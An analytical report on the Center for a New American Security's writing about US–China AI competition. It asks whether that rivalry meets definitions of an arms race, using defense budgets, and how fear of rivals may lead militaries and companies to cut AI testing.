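# The Center for a New American Security on AI competition and a race to the bottom on safety

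## CNAS, its authors and the words they use

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank that studies defense and foreign policy. Its writers have published a good deal on artificial intelligence (AI) and China. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre warned that armed forces that believe they are in a race may cut their testing short and field AI systems prone to accidents. In *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), Bill Drexel urged the United States to extend its AI advantage over China "to the greatest extent possible", while granting that advocates of AI safety fear such a race. It is hard to follow both pieces of advice, because trying hard to stay ahead tends, on Scharre's account, to make a country careless.

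Scharre's second book, *Four Battlegrounds*, is about how the United States can prevail over China in AI, and in it he warns that the country could lose its military dominance if it moves too slowly. But in an interview with TIME he also worried about industrial accidents and accidents with weapons that use AI, and said some systems may be too dangerous to build at all. He acknowledged that this is a minority view among national-security people, who tend to put staying ahead of competitors first.

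### The institution and its money

Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded CNAS in 2007. CNAS's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists 45 to 50 full-time staff and a budget of $13.6 million in fiscal year 2023. Much of the center's influence comes from people who move between it and government. Robert Work, its chief executive in 2013 and 2014, later became deputy secretary of defense. Responsible Statecraft's *American primacy on the menu for big industry donors at CNAS* (2021), a critical article, counted at least 16 former affiliates in the new Biden administration. The Trump administration has been less welcoming. The Department of War's *Aligning Senior Service College Opportunities with American Values* (2026), a memorandum ending fellowships for officers, includes CNAS, with two military students, in its list of universities and think tanks.

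Of CNAS's seven research programs, the Technology and National Security Program is the most relevant to this report. It covers AI, biotechnology and quantum science. It publishes policy research, brings officials and technologists together, and recommends measures to the United States and its allies. The program describes its purpose as securing "America's edge in emerging technologies" while managing risks to security and democratic values.

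Two foundations have paid for much of CNAS's AI work. Scharre thanks Open Philanthropy and the Carnegie Corporation of New York in his 2021 article. In a June 2026 CNAS report, Daniel Remler thanks Coefficient Giving, the name Open Philanthropy took in November 2025.

Open Philanthropy treats advanced AI as a possible global catastrophe, and its early grants to CNAS funded warnings about the risks. According to Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security*, a grant in August 2017 allowed Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, to write *Technology Roulette*, a report for security officials on the risk of losing control of advanced technology. In September 2018, another $400,352 paid for Danzig to take those ideas to officials in Washington and abroad. A grant of $101,187 supported a working group on the risks of militarized AI. Open Philanthropy later recommended the largest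 of these grants, $5,149,398 over three years, for work on AI policy and governance. That is an average of about $1.7 million a year, or an eighth of the center's 2023 budget.

Carnegie's grants are harder to assign to one side. The first AI project listed in Carnegie Corporation's *Center for a New American Security* is a 2018 project on AI and international security. In 2021 and 2023 the foundation paid for Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks among experts, in this case from states with nuclear weapons. The 2021 grant was for drafting agreements on human control over nuclear launches and on incidents between autonomous systems. A 2024 grant for a project on US–China competition was for CNAS both to study how to blunt technological breakthroughs by China and to keep talking with Chinese and Russian experts about military AI, including a shared glossary of terms.

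Arms manufacturers and other Pentagon contractors also donate to CNAS. The Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) put their gifts at $1.42 million in 2024, the second-largest total among think tanks that disclose their donors. The Quincy Institute campaigns against this kind of funding. It also found that about 40 percent of think tanks disclose nothing, so CNAS ranks so high partly because it publishes its list. The donor page for the center's capital campaign, from August 2024, lists Boeing in the $200,000 to $999,000 band and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt in the band below. CNAS answers critics by pointing to a letter it sends donors, which states that it keeps full control over any content they help to pay for.

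Donors may well influence which subjects get studied, but their names are a poor guide to what an author will conclude and no guide to whether the conclusion is right. Contractors stand to gain from higher military spending, and a foundation worried about catastrophe stands to gain if its worries spread, so a reader can find a donor behind either half of the puzzle. But particular texts don't fit this pattern. The same foundation paid for Remler's report, which dwells on the dangers of Chinese AI, and for Danzig's warning about losing control.

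### Four authors and no house view

*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) carries the standard notice that CNAS "does not take institutional positions on policy issues" and that its publications reflect only their authors' views. "The CNAS argument" is therefore shorthand for work by a handful of named people, and two CNAS texts can disagree without anyone contradicting themselves. Still, these people are familiar with one another's work. Scharre directs the center's studies, and Remler thanks him for comments on a draft.

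Scharre served as an Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan and led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. He published his main text on racing in the *Texas National Security Review* in June 2021. CNAS lists Jacob Stokes as deputy director of its Indo-Pacific Security Program, and he worked on Joe Biden's security staff when Biden was vice president. *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI*, which Stokes published with Alexander Sullivan and Noah Greene on July 25, 2023, traces five ways in which military AI could upset stability between the two countries. Stokes presented *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* to a congressional commission in February 2024. Drexel published *Promethean Rivalry* on April 22, 2025, and is now a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, another Washington think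 tank. Remler led AI policy in the office of the State Department's technology envoy before joining CNAS. Remler's *Red Lines*, published in June 2026, examines what Chinese systems can already do, whereas most of the debate is about how far behind they are.

The dates matter when you read the four together. Scharre wrote before ChatGPT was released, about armed forces that were mostly still experimenting with AI. By the time Remler wrote, at least seven Chinese companies were producing advanced systems that anyone in the world could download.

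### Three terms that carry the argument

Journalists and officials usually call the rivalry an arms race, which in the scholarly sense means abnormally fast growth in rivals' military spending. Scharre prefers "security dilemma". He takes the term from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who used it in 1978 for a situation in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. In Scharre's example, one military hands more decisions to machines so that it can react faster, and its rival, now slower, does the same. If this continues, neither gains an advantage and both have less control over their own forces.

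Scharre cites a caution from another scholar, Charles Glaser, that making a rival less secure is not bad in itself, since a rival who feels exposed may be less inclined to attack. The problem is how the rival responds. So a person can accept that the United States and China are in a security dilemma and still think the United States should compete. The decision depends on how China is likely to respond and how much harm that response would do.

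A "race to the bottom" on safety is a narrower idea. Suppose two navies each plan two years of trials for an underwater drone. One hears that the other will field its drone in a year, and halves its own trials. The second navy learns of this and does the same. Both drones enter service a year early, so neither navy has gained a lead, and each understands its drone less well than it would have after full trials. The first navy's belief about its rival can start this process even if it is false.

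The speed example and the drone example both describe dangers that come from rivalry, but the dangers are different. The hurried drone is dangerous because it may not work, so more testing helps. Testing does little about machines that fight too fast for their commanders, because those machines may be working exactly as designed.

Drexel uses "race to the bottom" more broadly, to describe a decline in the norms that limit what states permit themselves in automated warfare, surveillance or genetic engineering. He thinks the danger arises when China nearly equals the United States and will not cooperate, whereas Scharre attributes it to the wish to field a system before a competitor does. A large American lead would remedy the problem as Drexel defines it, but it would not necessarily prevent hasty testing. Readers who miss this difference in meaning will think the two men contradict each other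 more directly than they do.

Scharre's version of the race to the bottom involves cuts to TEVV, the Pentagon's abbreviation for test, evaluation, verification and validation. For software that picks out tanks in drone video, testers run it on footage of tanks in snow, in dust and under camouflage nets, and evaluators judge whether the scores are good enough for the mission. Verification checks that the software meets its written specification, while validation checks that software built to that specification does the job the crew needs. Developers can cut any of these steps short. The developers of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, carried out 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard because they were short of time.

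AI makes this work harder. A neural network learns its behavior from data rather than following rules written by programmers, and it may fail on inputs that nobody thought to try. Scharre quotes JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, which in 2017 doubted whether the usual methods of software verification would work on such systems at all. A military can therefore field an unreliable system without skipping any tests, because nobody yet knows how to check it properly. This problem would exist without a race, though racing would make it worse.

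The word "safety" also has more than one meaning. In Scharre's article it means that a system is reliable and stays under human control. Remler points out that China's 2025 AI safety framework counts "challenges to existing social order" among its safety risks, and he regards Chinese AI regulation as a tool of political control. A Chinese chatbot might therefore pass a demanding government safety review without being tested for reliability or human control.

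### Three competitions

Talk of "the AI race" usually runs together three contests, with different competitors and different prizes.

Scharre's 2021 article and Stokes's report are mainly about armed forces competing to put AI to military use. The organization that shortens the tests is, broadly, the one whose people will use the system, so it has strong reasons to want equipment that works. Scharre acknowledges this, noting that militaries often specify sturdier products than civilian buyers do, even if those products are somewhat heavier or less convenient. But he argues that fear of a rival can outweigh those reasons, especially in wartime.

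Competition for customers puts clear pressure on companies to release products early. A CNAS commentary in the South China Morning Post (2023) said that competition had led technology firms to field unsafe AI systems, citing Microsoft's and Google's hasty release of chatbots. It urged states to avoid the same temptation with military AI. Scharre had drawn a similar parallel with self-driving cars and airliner autopilots. Later writers worry about competition between companies in itself, not just as a lesson for militaries. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage warned that the rush to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level across a wide variety of tasks, is already causing developers to cut corners.

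Microsoft and Google's rush in 2023 is good evidence that competition can lower standards, but very weak evidence that competition *with China* does, because both firms are American. They would have had most of the same reasons to rush if China had no AI industry, and a wider American lead over China would do little to change the competition between them.

Drexel focuses on the contest between states over national AI strength, which he measures in computing power, data, talent and institutions. Scharre recognizes this contest too, and thinks its long-run effects may be larger than those of military AI. He cites figures from the historian Paul Kennedy. In 1790 China had roughly a third of the world's manufacturing output, and Europe and India had about a quarter each. By 1900, after Europe had industrialized, Europe's share was 62 percent and China's was 6 percent. Someone who expects AI to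 redistribute power on that scale will find it hard to recommend going slowly.

It is less obvious how this national contest would lower safety standards, because a country does not release a product and so has no single test to skip. The contest would have to lower them through other people's decisions. For example, a government might loosen its rules for AI companies to avoid holding them back, or press its armed forces to adopt commercial systems sooner.

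The three contests do affect one another, especially in China. Remler describes Beijing's policy of military-civil fusion, which is meant to give the armed forces access to commercial advances. He concedes that practical obstacles slow this down, but holds that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political freedom to refuse. Scharre notes that most AI investment in the United States is private and that most of it has nothing to do with weapons. A military that wants the best systems will often have to start from commercial ones, and may then inherit flaws that a company missed because it skipped tests to beat a competitor to market.

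## Whether the rivalry is an arms race, by definitions and budgets

Politicians who talk about an AI arms race seldom say which of these contests they mean. At a Democratic presidential debate in late 2019, Andrew Yang said the United States was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China right now". As Foreign Policy (2019) noted, Yang's evidence was China's access to data and its investment in research, and neither is a weapon. Will Roper, then the US Air Force's chief buyer, was talking about the military when he warned in 2020 of a "digital arms race with China". Scharre thinks the phrase is wrong even for military AI, and his reasons can be checked against budgets.

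### Scharre's case in 2021

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre first addresses the word "arms". He writes that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a missile or a tank. The same image-recognition methods can find a tank in drone footage or a tumor in a scan, so a country that spends heavily on AI may be doing little to arm itself.

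He concedes that countries may be in a technology race across their wider economies, and he cites more of Kennedy's industrial history to show the stakes. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialized early, but rose only 7 percent in Russia, which industrialized late. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. If AI matters as much as industrial machinery did, a country that adopts it slowly will be at a military disadvantage even if its rivals never build an AI weapon.

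For the armed forces themselves, Scharre uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which reserves the term "arms race" for countries whose military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time. The rivalry must drive that growth, rather than an unrelated domestic cause. The countries must also have roughly comparable capabilities, and foreign and defense policies that depend heavily on each other's. Wallace put the historical growth of military spending at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and the abnormal growth of an arms race at more than 10 percent, sometimes 20 to 25.

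Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions about comparable power and entangled policies, but says they do not meet the one about spending. Bloomberg Government found about $5 billion of AI-related research and development in the US defense budget for fiscal year 2020, or roughly 0.7 percent of the total of over $700 billion. According to Luisa Rodriguez's summary of a later interview with the career advice group 80,000 Hours, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1 percent.

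This argument has a gap, because 0.7 percent is a size, while Wallace's criterion is a rate of growth, and a small budget can grow very fast. The argument does work for total spending. If the Pentagon had doubled its AI research in 2021, the extra $5 billion would have raised the total by only 0.7 percent. To lift the growth of the whole budget from a normal 5 percent to 10 percent, AI spending would have had to rise by $35 billion in a single year, to eight times its level. That increase would have looked absurd in 2021, but by 2026 the Pentagon was asking for more than that.

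The general-purpose argument is also weaker here than it seems. Wallace counted military outlays, which have always included things other than weapons, such as fuel and barracks, so a data center counts if the Pentagon pays for it. The argument does matter for measurement. Nobody can count AI systems the way British and German admirals could count each other's battleships before the First World War, so every figure for "AI spending" depends on what the person counting chose to include.

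### The test on total military spending

The table below applies Wallace's thresholds to everything the two countries spend on their armed forces.

| Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2025, average per year, after inflation | 1.2% | 5.5% |
| 2025, after inflation | −7.5% | 7.4% |
| 2026 budget, before inflation | 17.1% | 7.0% |
| 2027 request without the one-time package, before inflation | 9.0% | not yet announced |
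| 2027 request with the package, before inflation | 43.7% | not yet announced |

The first two rows come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which compiles the standard figures on military spending. SIPRI (2026) put American spending in 2025 at $954 billion, 11 percent more than in 2016, and Chinese spending at an estimated $336 billion, 62 percent more than in 2016. Over those nine years, the increases average 1.2 and 5.5 percent a year. China's average is slightly above Wallace's normal range, but neither country's is near 10 percent. China's 7.4 percent increase in 2025 was its largest annual rise in a decade.

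Scharre describes arms races as taking "ever-greater shares of national treasure", and that has not happened either. SIPRI estimates that China spent 1.7 percent of its economic output on its armed forces in 2025, the same share as its average since 2016. The American share fell from 3.4 to 3.1 percent. These figures suggest that China is modernizing its forces at a steady rate as its economy grows, while military spending in the richer United States has mostly stood still.

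The drop in American military spending in 2025 had little to do with China. SIPRI counts military aid as spending by the donor, and Congress approved no new military aid for Ukraine that year. Nan Tian, who runs SIPRI's program on military spending, said the decline was "likely to be short-lived", according to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter.

Outsiders do not know exactly what China spends on its military. CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* compares the official 2025 budget of about $246.5 billion with SIPRI's higher figure and a similar one, $341 billion, from the International Institute for Strategic Studies. The Pentagon has said that real spending may be 32 to 63 percent above the official budget, which would mean roughly $325 billion to $400 billion. This uncertainty matters less for the growth test, because if hidden spending grows at the same rate as the published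 budget, the published growth rate is right even though the level is wrong. Caffrey's *Budget Brief* reports that the official budget rose 7 percent for 2026, to 1,909.6 billion yuan.

The American figures for 2026 and 2027 are harder to interpret. The Department of War's (formerly the Defense Department's) *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) gives totals of $861.9 billion for fiscal 2025, $1,009.1 billion for 2026 and $1,450.0 billion requested for 2027. The increase from 2025 to 2026 is 17.1 percent. Inflation would have to exceed 6 percent to bring that below Wallace's threshold, so by these figures the United States has crossed it.

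But a budget is permission to spend, and Wallace's definition concerns actual spending. About $151.5 billion of the 2026 total is one-time money from a law passed in 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes the department for having committed only half of such funds almost a year after the law passed. Counting half of the one-time money lowers the increase to about 8 percent, which is fast by Wallace's standard but not an arms race.

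The size of the 2027 increase depends on another one-time package, of $350 billion. The administration wants Congress to pass it through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Rainey (2026), in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*, reported on November 12 that the full request looked unlikely to pass. A week later Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said a bill of that size was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill as Rogers doubts $350B reconciliation* (2026). Without the package, the 2027 request is 9.0 percent above 2026 before adjusting for inflation.

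If Congress passed the whole request, the 44 percent increase would certainly be abnormal, but Wallace's definition requires simultaneous growth, and China's budget is rising by only 7 percent. The definition also requires that the rivalry cause the growth, and much of the U.S. increase would have nothing to do with China. The Department of War lists deterring China among its main aims, and its request includes $11.7 billion for forces and bases in the Pacific. But the request also includes tens of billions for minerals, missile defense at home and repairs to barracks. Rogers wanted a smaller package to fill a hole in the budget "that Venezuela and Iran have created".

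Scharre was right that, measured by total spending, the two countries were not in an arms race up to 2025. Since then the United States has moved toward the threshold, and may have crossed it, while China has not.

### The test on AI spending alone

Scharre's calculation assumed that AI is too small a part of the budget to matter, which no longer holds for the 2027 request. The Department of War asks for $58.5 billion for AI and the networks that link commanders across the services, plus $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems. If the categories do not overlap, they total $112.5 billion, or 7.8 percent of the request.

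Most of this is in the one-time package. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) includes $46.0 billion for AI infrastructure. That is mainly for computing centers, some of them beside regional commands, and for smaller computers in containers that troops can take into the field. Another $53.6 billion is for drones and defenses against drones. With two smaller AI items, the total is $102.5 billion, about a tenth of the fiscal 2026 budget. An addition of that size could take the Pentagon's total past Wallace's threshold even if nothing else grew much.

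Congress seems unlikely to approve it in that form. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill would move nearly $69 billion of the package into regular funding, but mostly for munitions, missile defense and fighter aircraft, according to the committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. The bill includes $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems.

Removing the two largest one-time sums, $46.0 billion for infrastructure and $39.2 billion for drones, leaves at most $27 billion for AI and autonomy in 2027. The 2026 request was $13.4 billion, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025). On these figures, AI and autonomy funding would double in a year even if the package fails. The rise from $5 billion in 2020 to $13.4 billion in 2026 averages 18 percent a year, well inside Wallace's range for an arms race.

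These growth rates are much less reliable than they look, because the figures behind them cover different things. Of the $13.4 billion, $9.4 billion was for aerial drones, $1.7 billion for vessels and $734 million for underwater systems. That leaves about $1.6 billion for everything else, less than the $5 billion Bloomberg Government found in 2020. Bloomberg's figure counts AI-related research anywhere in the budget, while the $13.4 billion is for a new category made up mostly of machines, so the gap does not mean the Pentagon cut its AI work by two-thirds. The 2027 figure covers a third category, because it adds command networks. The new computing centers have no growth rate, since Defence Blog, a site on military affairs, found no money under that procurement heading in 2025 or 2026.

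China's AI spending is even harder to track. The best estimate comes from CSET, a Georgetown University research center on security and technology, whose researchers read contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, had published between April and November 2020. About 1.9 percent of them concerned AI or autonomy. The researchers inferred from this that the PLA was probably spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, and The Record gives the top of their range as $2.7 billion. An analysis in Breaking Defense (2021) covered nearly the same months and found that more than one in 20 contracts from the PLA's main service branches involved AI or "intelligent" equipment. The share depends heavily on which part of the PLA issued the contracts and on how AI is defined. Both analyses found that the two militaries were spending about the same on AI, even though the overall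 American military budget was several hundred billion dollars larger.

That rough equality in 2020 makes the later American increases more striking, but it doesn't show whether China has kept pace, because measuring growth requires two totals and the 2020 contracts provide only one. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and they found no request for a major weapons system. The PLA seems to be trying many things cheaply, but it does not publish its classified purchases, which is where an expensive program would be.

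The two tests therefore have different results for the United States. Its total spending grew slowly up to 2025, while its AI spending has grown quickly by almost any measure. The AI test cannot be applied to the two countries together because figures for China's AI spending are missing.

Wallace's distinction is a reason to apply the test to total spending. A state that adopts a new technology is not automatically in an arms race, even when it has a rival in mind. Spending on any new technology starts near zero, so it will nearly always grow by more than 10 percent at first. The US military's spending on computers must once have grown that fast.

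### Why Scharre prefers "security dilemma"

Scharre wants a term that fits the danger he is worried about, which need not cost much. Handing a decision from an officer to software may even save money. Two countries could automate most of their air defenses while their budgets stayed flat, and Wallace's test would not detect it. "Security dilemma" covers this case because it describes how one side's steps affect the other side's safety, whatever those steps cost.

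An ordinary arms race can also leave both sides worse off, since each may spend heavily and end up in the same relative position. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre focuses more on losses caused by changes in how wars are fought. His example is poison gas, which Germany developed in the First World War partly because it feared French work on chemical weapons. Soldiers on both sides then suffered more, and neither army gained a significant advantage.

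AI would make warfare faster. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked what the United States should do if competitors "go to Terminators" and the machines make decisions faster than people do, "even if they're bad". A military that keeps its officers in charge might make better decisions and still lose because it makes them too late. Some Chinese scholars write of a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions, and American writers call much the same thing "hyperwar".

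Scharre is willing to call this spiral of automation an "arms race in speed", but only in the biological sense. Biologists use "arms race" for cases in which two species, or rivals within one species, evolve in response to each other, so the term in this sense doesn't refer to spending. As cheetahs get faster, only the faster gazelles survive to breed, and then only the faster cheetahs eat. After many generations both run much faster than their ancestors did, but cheetahs catch about as many gazelles as before.

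Armies that speed up their operations may lose control of them. Stock exchanges have already had this problem. Programs that trade within milliseconds have contributed to "flash crashes", in which prices collapse within minutes, and regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far. Countries at war have no regulator to pause the fighting. Scharre argues that if their forces act faster than political leaders can follow, the leaders may find it hard to limit or end a war.

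In 2021 this was mostly a forecast. Militaries had given machines this kind of control only for narrow jobs such as shooting down incoming rockets. There is now more evidence that both sides want speed. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA is seeking AI to speed up its decisions, including one system to control more than 80 aircraft at once, and they describe the American military as experimenting for the same purpose. But the PLA also sees software that advises commanders as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps, a reason it would have even without any American AI program. The PLA's requests for such systems show that China wants to move faster, but not how far it is responding to the United States.

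### Private money, looser definitions and different goals

One could object that the budget test leaves out private investment, which is most of the money. Scharre replies that including it would raise the total but make the spending look even less like an arms race, since most private investment is not for weapons.

The reply is sound as a point about definitions but weaker as a reason for calm, because a model that a company trains to write software may also find weaknesses in an enemy's networks. Whether spending counts as military also depends partly on who pays for construction. A computing center is a military outlay if the Pentagon builds it, but if the Pentagon rents the same computers from a company, the construction appears in the company's accounts. The $46 billion request would move some AI infrastructure from private to military accounts, so measured military spending would rise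 by more than military capability.

Other critics say that Wallace's definition is too strict. Scholars have proposed several others, with different thresholds or none. Scharre acknowledges this but answers that nearly all of them involve military spending or forces growing faster than normal. He has not always used the term "arms race" so carefully. TIME paraphrased him as worrying that poor coordination between countries could lead to "a dangerous arms race".

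A better version of this objection starts from Scharre's historical examples. The Anglo-German race was in warships and the American–Soviet one was in nuclear weapons, so a race can concern a single class of weapon. Armed drones are such a class, though AI as a whole is not. ExecutiveGov reports that the 2027 request for drones and counter-drone technology is over $74 billion, triple the 2026 level. The researchers who signed a 2015 open letter against a "global AI arms race" were writing about autonomous weapons, and their warning has held up better on that subject than the phrase "AI arms race" has for AI in general. An arms race in drones is plausible, but the budgets do not establish one, because there is no comparable total for China and the Department of War attributes its drone program to lessons from recent conflicts.

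Some analysts doubt that there is a single US–China AI race of any kind. Heather Roff, whom Scharre cites, wrote in 2019 that the arms-race framing "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". A common version of this view today is that the two countries are not really racing because they have different goals: American companies are trying to reach AGI, while Beijing cares more about getting existing AI into factories and public services. Scharre has moved some way toward this position. In Rodriguez's summary, he calls the military contest an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to whichever organization is better at changing its habits to use the technology.

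The point about different goals is stronger for the economy than for the armed forces, because two sides can be in a security dilemma without wanting the same thing. Many of the requests that Probasco and colleagues read were for ways to detect American ships and submarines or to counteract American satellites. If its submarines become easier to find, the US Navy is less safe, whatever China's leaders think about AGI.

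If China has different goals and is not trying to build AGI first, an American developer that delays a model for three more months of testing gives up less of an advantage to China than it fears.

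## The argument that competition lowers safety standards

Even a mistaken fear of China can lead a country to shorten its testing of AI systems. Scharre centered *Killer Apps* (Foreign Affairs, 2019) on this idea, writing that the perception of a race is more dangerous than falling behind in AI because it will prompt every country to deploy unsafe systems. He returned to the idea in the safety section of *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, focusing mainly on armed forces.

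### Six premises

Scharre doesn't number his steps, but together the two articles give an argument like this:

1. AI systems often fail in conditions that differ from those their developers prepared them for.
2. Finding those failures through testing takes a lot of time and money.
3. Governments expect an advantage from fielding a system before their rivals do.
4. Each government believes that its rivals are rushing.
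5. Each government therefore tests less than it would have without the rivalry.
6. An accident with a poorly tested system can hurt the country that fielded it as well as its rivals, and it can escalate a conflict.

If all six premises are true, competition can leave every country less safe, including the one that fields its system first. All six are empirical, so evidence can count against each. The advice that governments should test thoroughly anyway also depends on a value judgment that avoiding accidents is worth any advantage lost by delaying. A general who expects a war next year could accept all six premises and still field the system early.

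### The cyber tool

In Foreign Affairs, Scharre gives the example of an AI system that can hack into an adversary's networks undetected. The first government to deploy it would gain a huge advantage. A government worried that an adversary is working on something similar might feel compelled to cut testing short and deploy the system early.

He doesn't describe the accident that might follow, beyond warning that a faulty AI system used for cyberattacks could bring disaster on everyone involved. Suppose, for example, that testers try the tool on copies of networks they know well but skip tests on unfamiliar ones. Once deployed, the tool might spread from a military network to a hospital that uses the same equipment, or shut down an adversary's radar that the tool's operators only wanted to watch. The adversary would have to guess whether an attack had begun. The government that launched the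 tool might not be able to explain what had happened, because it had skipped the tests that would have revealed the problem.

Cyber tools fit the argument unusually well. Neither government can see what the other has, so each must rely mostly on suspicion. Going first also matters a great deal, because a hidden flaw in a network is useful only until somebody patches it. Being first matters less for much military AI. Software that predicts when a truck will need repairs, for example, is just as useful to an army whose rival got it a year earlier. If Scharre is right, the pressure to skip tests should be strongest for secret systems that reward the first user and weak for most others.

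### How a false belief can be enough

The adversary in this example may have no cyber tool at all. Suppose officials think an accident would harm their country as much as the adversary deploying first, and that they can prevent the adversary from being first by deploying now. Suppose also that skipping the remaining tests raises the chance of an accident by 20 percentage points. They should finish the tests if they think the chance of the adversary deploying in the meantime is below 20 percent, and skip them if they think it is higher. An intelligence report that raises their estimate from 10 to 30 percent reverses the decision, even if the report is false. The calculation leaves out harm to other countries unless the officials choose to count it.

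If a country rushes because it wrongly believes its adversary is rushing, and the adversary responds by rushing too, the belief becomes true. For this reason, Scharre warned in 2019 that talk of an arms race could become self-fulfilling, and he asked officials to tone it down. Michael Griffin, then the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, had said that there might be an AI arms race but that the United States had not yet joined it. Scharre objected that Griffin showed no concern for the risks of such a race.

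In 2021 Scharre made a similar complaint about Will Roper, the Air Force official who had warned of a "digital arms race". Roper did call for using AI "safely and effectively", but Scharre's article describes Roper's overriding emphasis as speed. Scharre has some sympathy for officials who talk this way. They are trying to move a slow bureaucracy, so they are reluctant to call the technology immature, and they may worry that talk of danger will put engineers off military work. But officials in Beijing can also hear speeches meant to speed up Pentagon purchasing.

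Senior officials have not taken his advice. Brookings' podcast *The Beijing Brief* (2026) played a clip of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". In another clip, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was "trailing substantially", so officials can evidently talk about keeping a lead without thinking they are losing. The host, Ryan Hass, observed that the administration often cites the race as a reason to limit regulation of AI companies. Such talk could lower safety standards by weakening the case for rules at home, even if China did not react.

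It is less clear that the talk has much effect abroad. Neither of Scharre's articles describes a foreign military shortening a test because of something an American official said. Chinese planners can also read the Pentagon's budget and watch its exercises, which are better evidence of American intentions than a slogan. Toning down the language would have few drawbacks, but it would probably not reassure anyone if the purchases continued at the same rate.

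Honest warnings about rivals, like boasts, can lead governments to lower their safety standards. Scharre praises the National Security Commission on AI, a body set up by Congress, for recommending vigorous competition while devoting a chapter to the risks of AI in warfare. The commission predicted that Russia and China would probably field AI systems tested less rigorously than American ones. That may well be true, and the commission used it to argue for careful testing. But the prediction also gives officials reason to believe that rivals are cutting corners, and in Scharre's account that belief makes governments cut corners too.

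### Militaries want weapons that work

Scharre thinks armed forces might manage the risks of AI more or less satisfactorily if they had no rival, because they have strong reasons to want equipment that works. They are also slow to adopt AI. He told 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that the US military was, charitably, five years behind the leading edge, and maybe more like ten, so it seems odd to worry that it will rush.

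He answers that a weapon goes through many stages, including research, prototypes, production and testing, and that a program can move slowly through most of them and still skip one. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to reach its first deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. A slow bureaucracy is therefore "no defense against shoddy testing and premature fielding". This seems right, and the slowness may even make things worse, because a program that is already years late is under pressure to save time, and much of the testing comes near the end.

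The wish for reliable weapons also helps only when the people in charge know that a weapon is unreliable. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found weaknesses throughout American weapons systems that hackers could exploit with fairly simple tools. Scharre noted in Foreign Affairs that the program managers had not known about the problems and dismissed the findings, saying the tests were unrealistic. He added in 2021 that an organization under pressure can distort its own view of a risk and so take a dangerous gamble without realizing it.

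Armed forces already tolerate considerable danger. More than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, and accidents of all kinds caused nearly 32 percent of deaths in the force. Scharre calls this "business as usual". But these figures are only loosely relevant to AI. A commander who accepts that realistic training will sometimes kill people gets a better-trained unit in return, and might be much less willing to accept software that fails in combat.

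Customers may also make commercial developers more cautious. According to CNAS (2026), governments and businesses tend to be more risk-averse than consumers when they buy AI, so a company that sells mainly to them has a reason to be careful. But buyers can reward reliability only if they can measure it.

The strength of these restraints in China is uncertain. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that the US military has fairly robust procedures for testing new weapons, and that he worries about the People's Liberation Army taking more risks because it feels behind. He suggested that if Xi Jinping orders a drone into service, a high failure rate may not stop its deployment. But the current and former Chinese officers he has talked to were skeptical of AI and wanted people to keep control of it.

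### What would refute each premise

The claim that AI fails in unfamiliar conditions has the most evidence. By 2019, cars on autopilot had driven into trucks and concrete barriers, and researchers had made a neural network read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign by putting a few black and white squares on it. Scharre still called AI systems brittle in 2025. He added that people make the problem worse by assuming that a machine that does one task well can do a similar one. He would be wrong if AI systems kept working when enemies tried to fool them in ways that no tester had thought of.

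Cheap tests that reliably predicted performance in the field would undermine the second premise, since competitors would save little by cutting them. Simulation may partly meet this need. By 2019 the self-driving car company Waymo had driven over ten million miles on public roads and was simulating another ten million every day. War is harder to simulate than traffic, because the enemy looks for situations that the simulation left out. Scharre's 2021 article reports that in 2019 the research organization RAND found the Pentagon's methods "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications".

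Officials expect an advantage from moving fast. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means that an AI system pursues the objectives its operators intend. In CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu quote this line and call the urgency of recent policy appropriate, but argue that alignment will become increasingly important.

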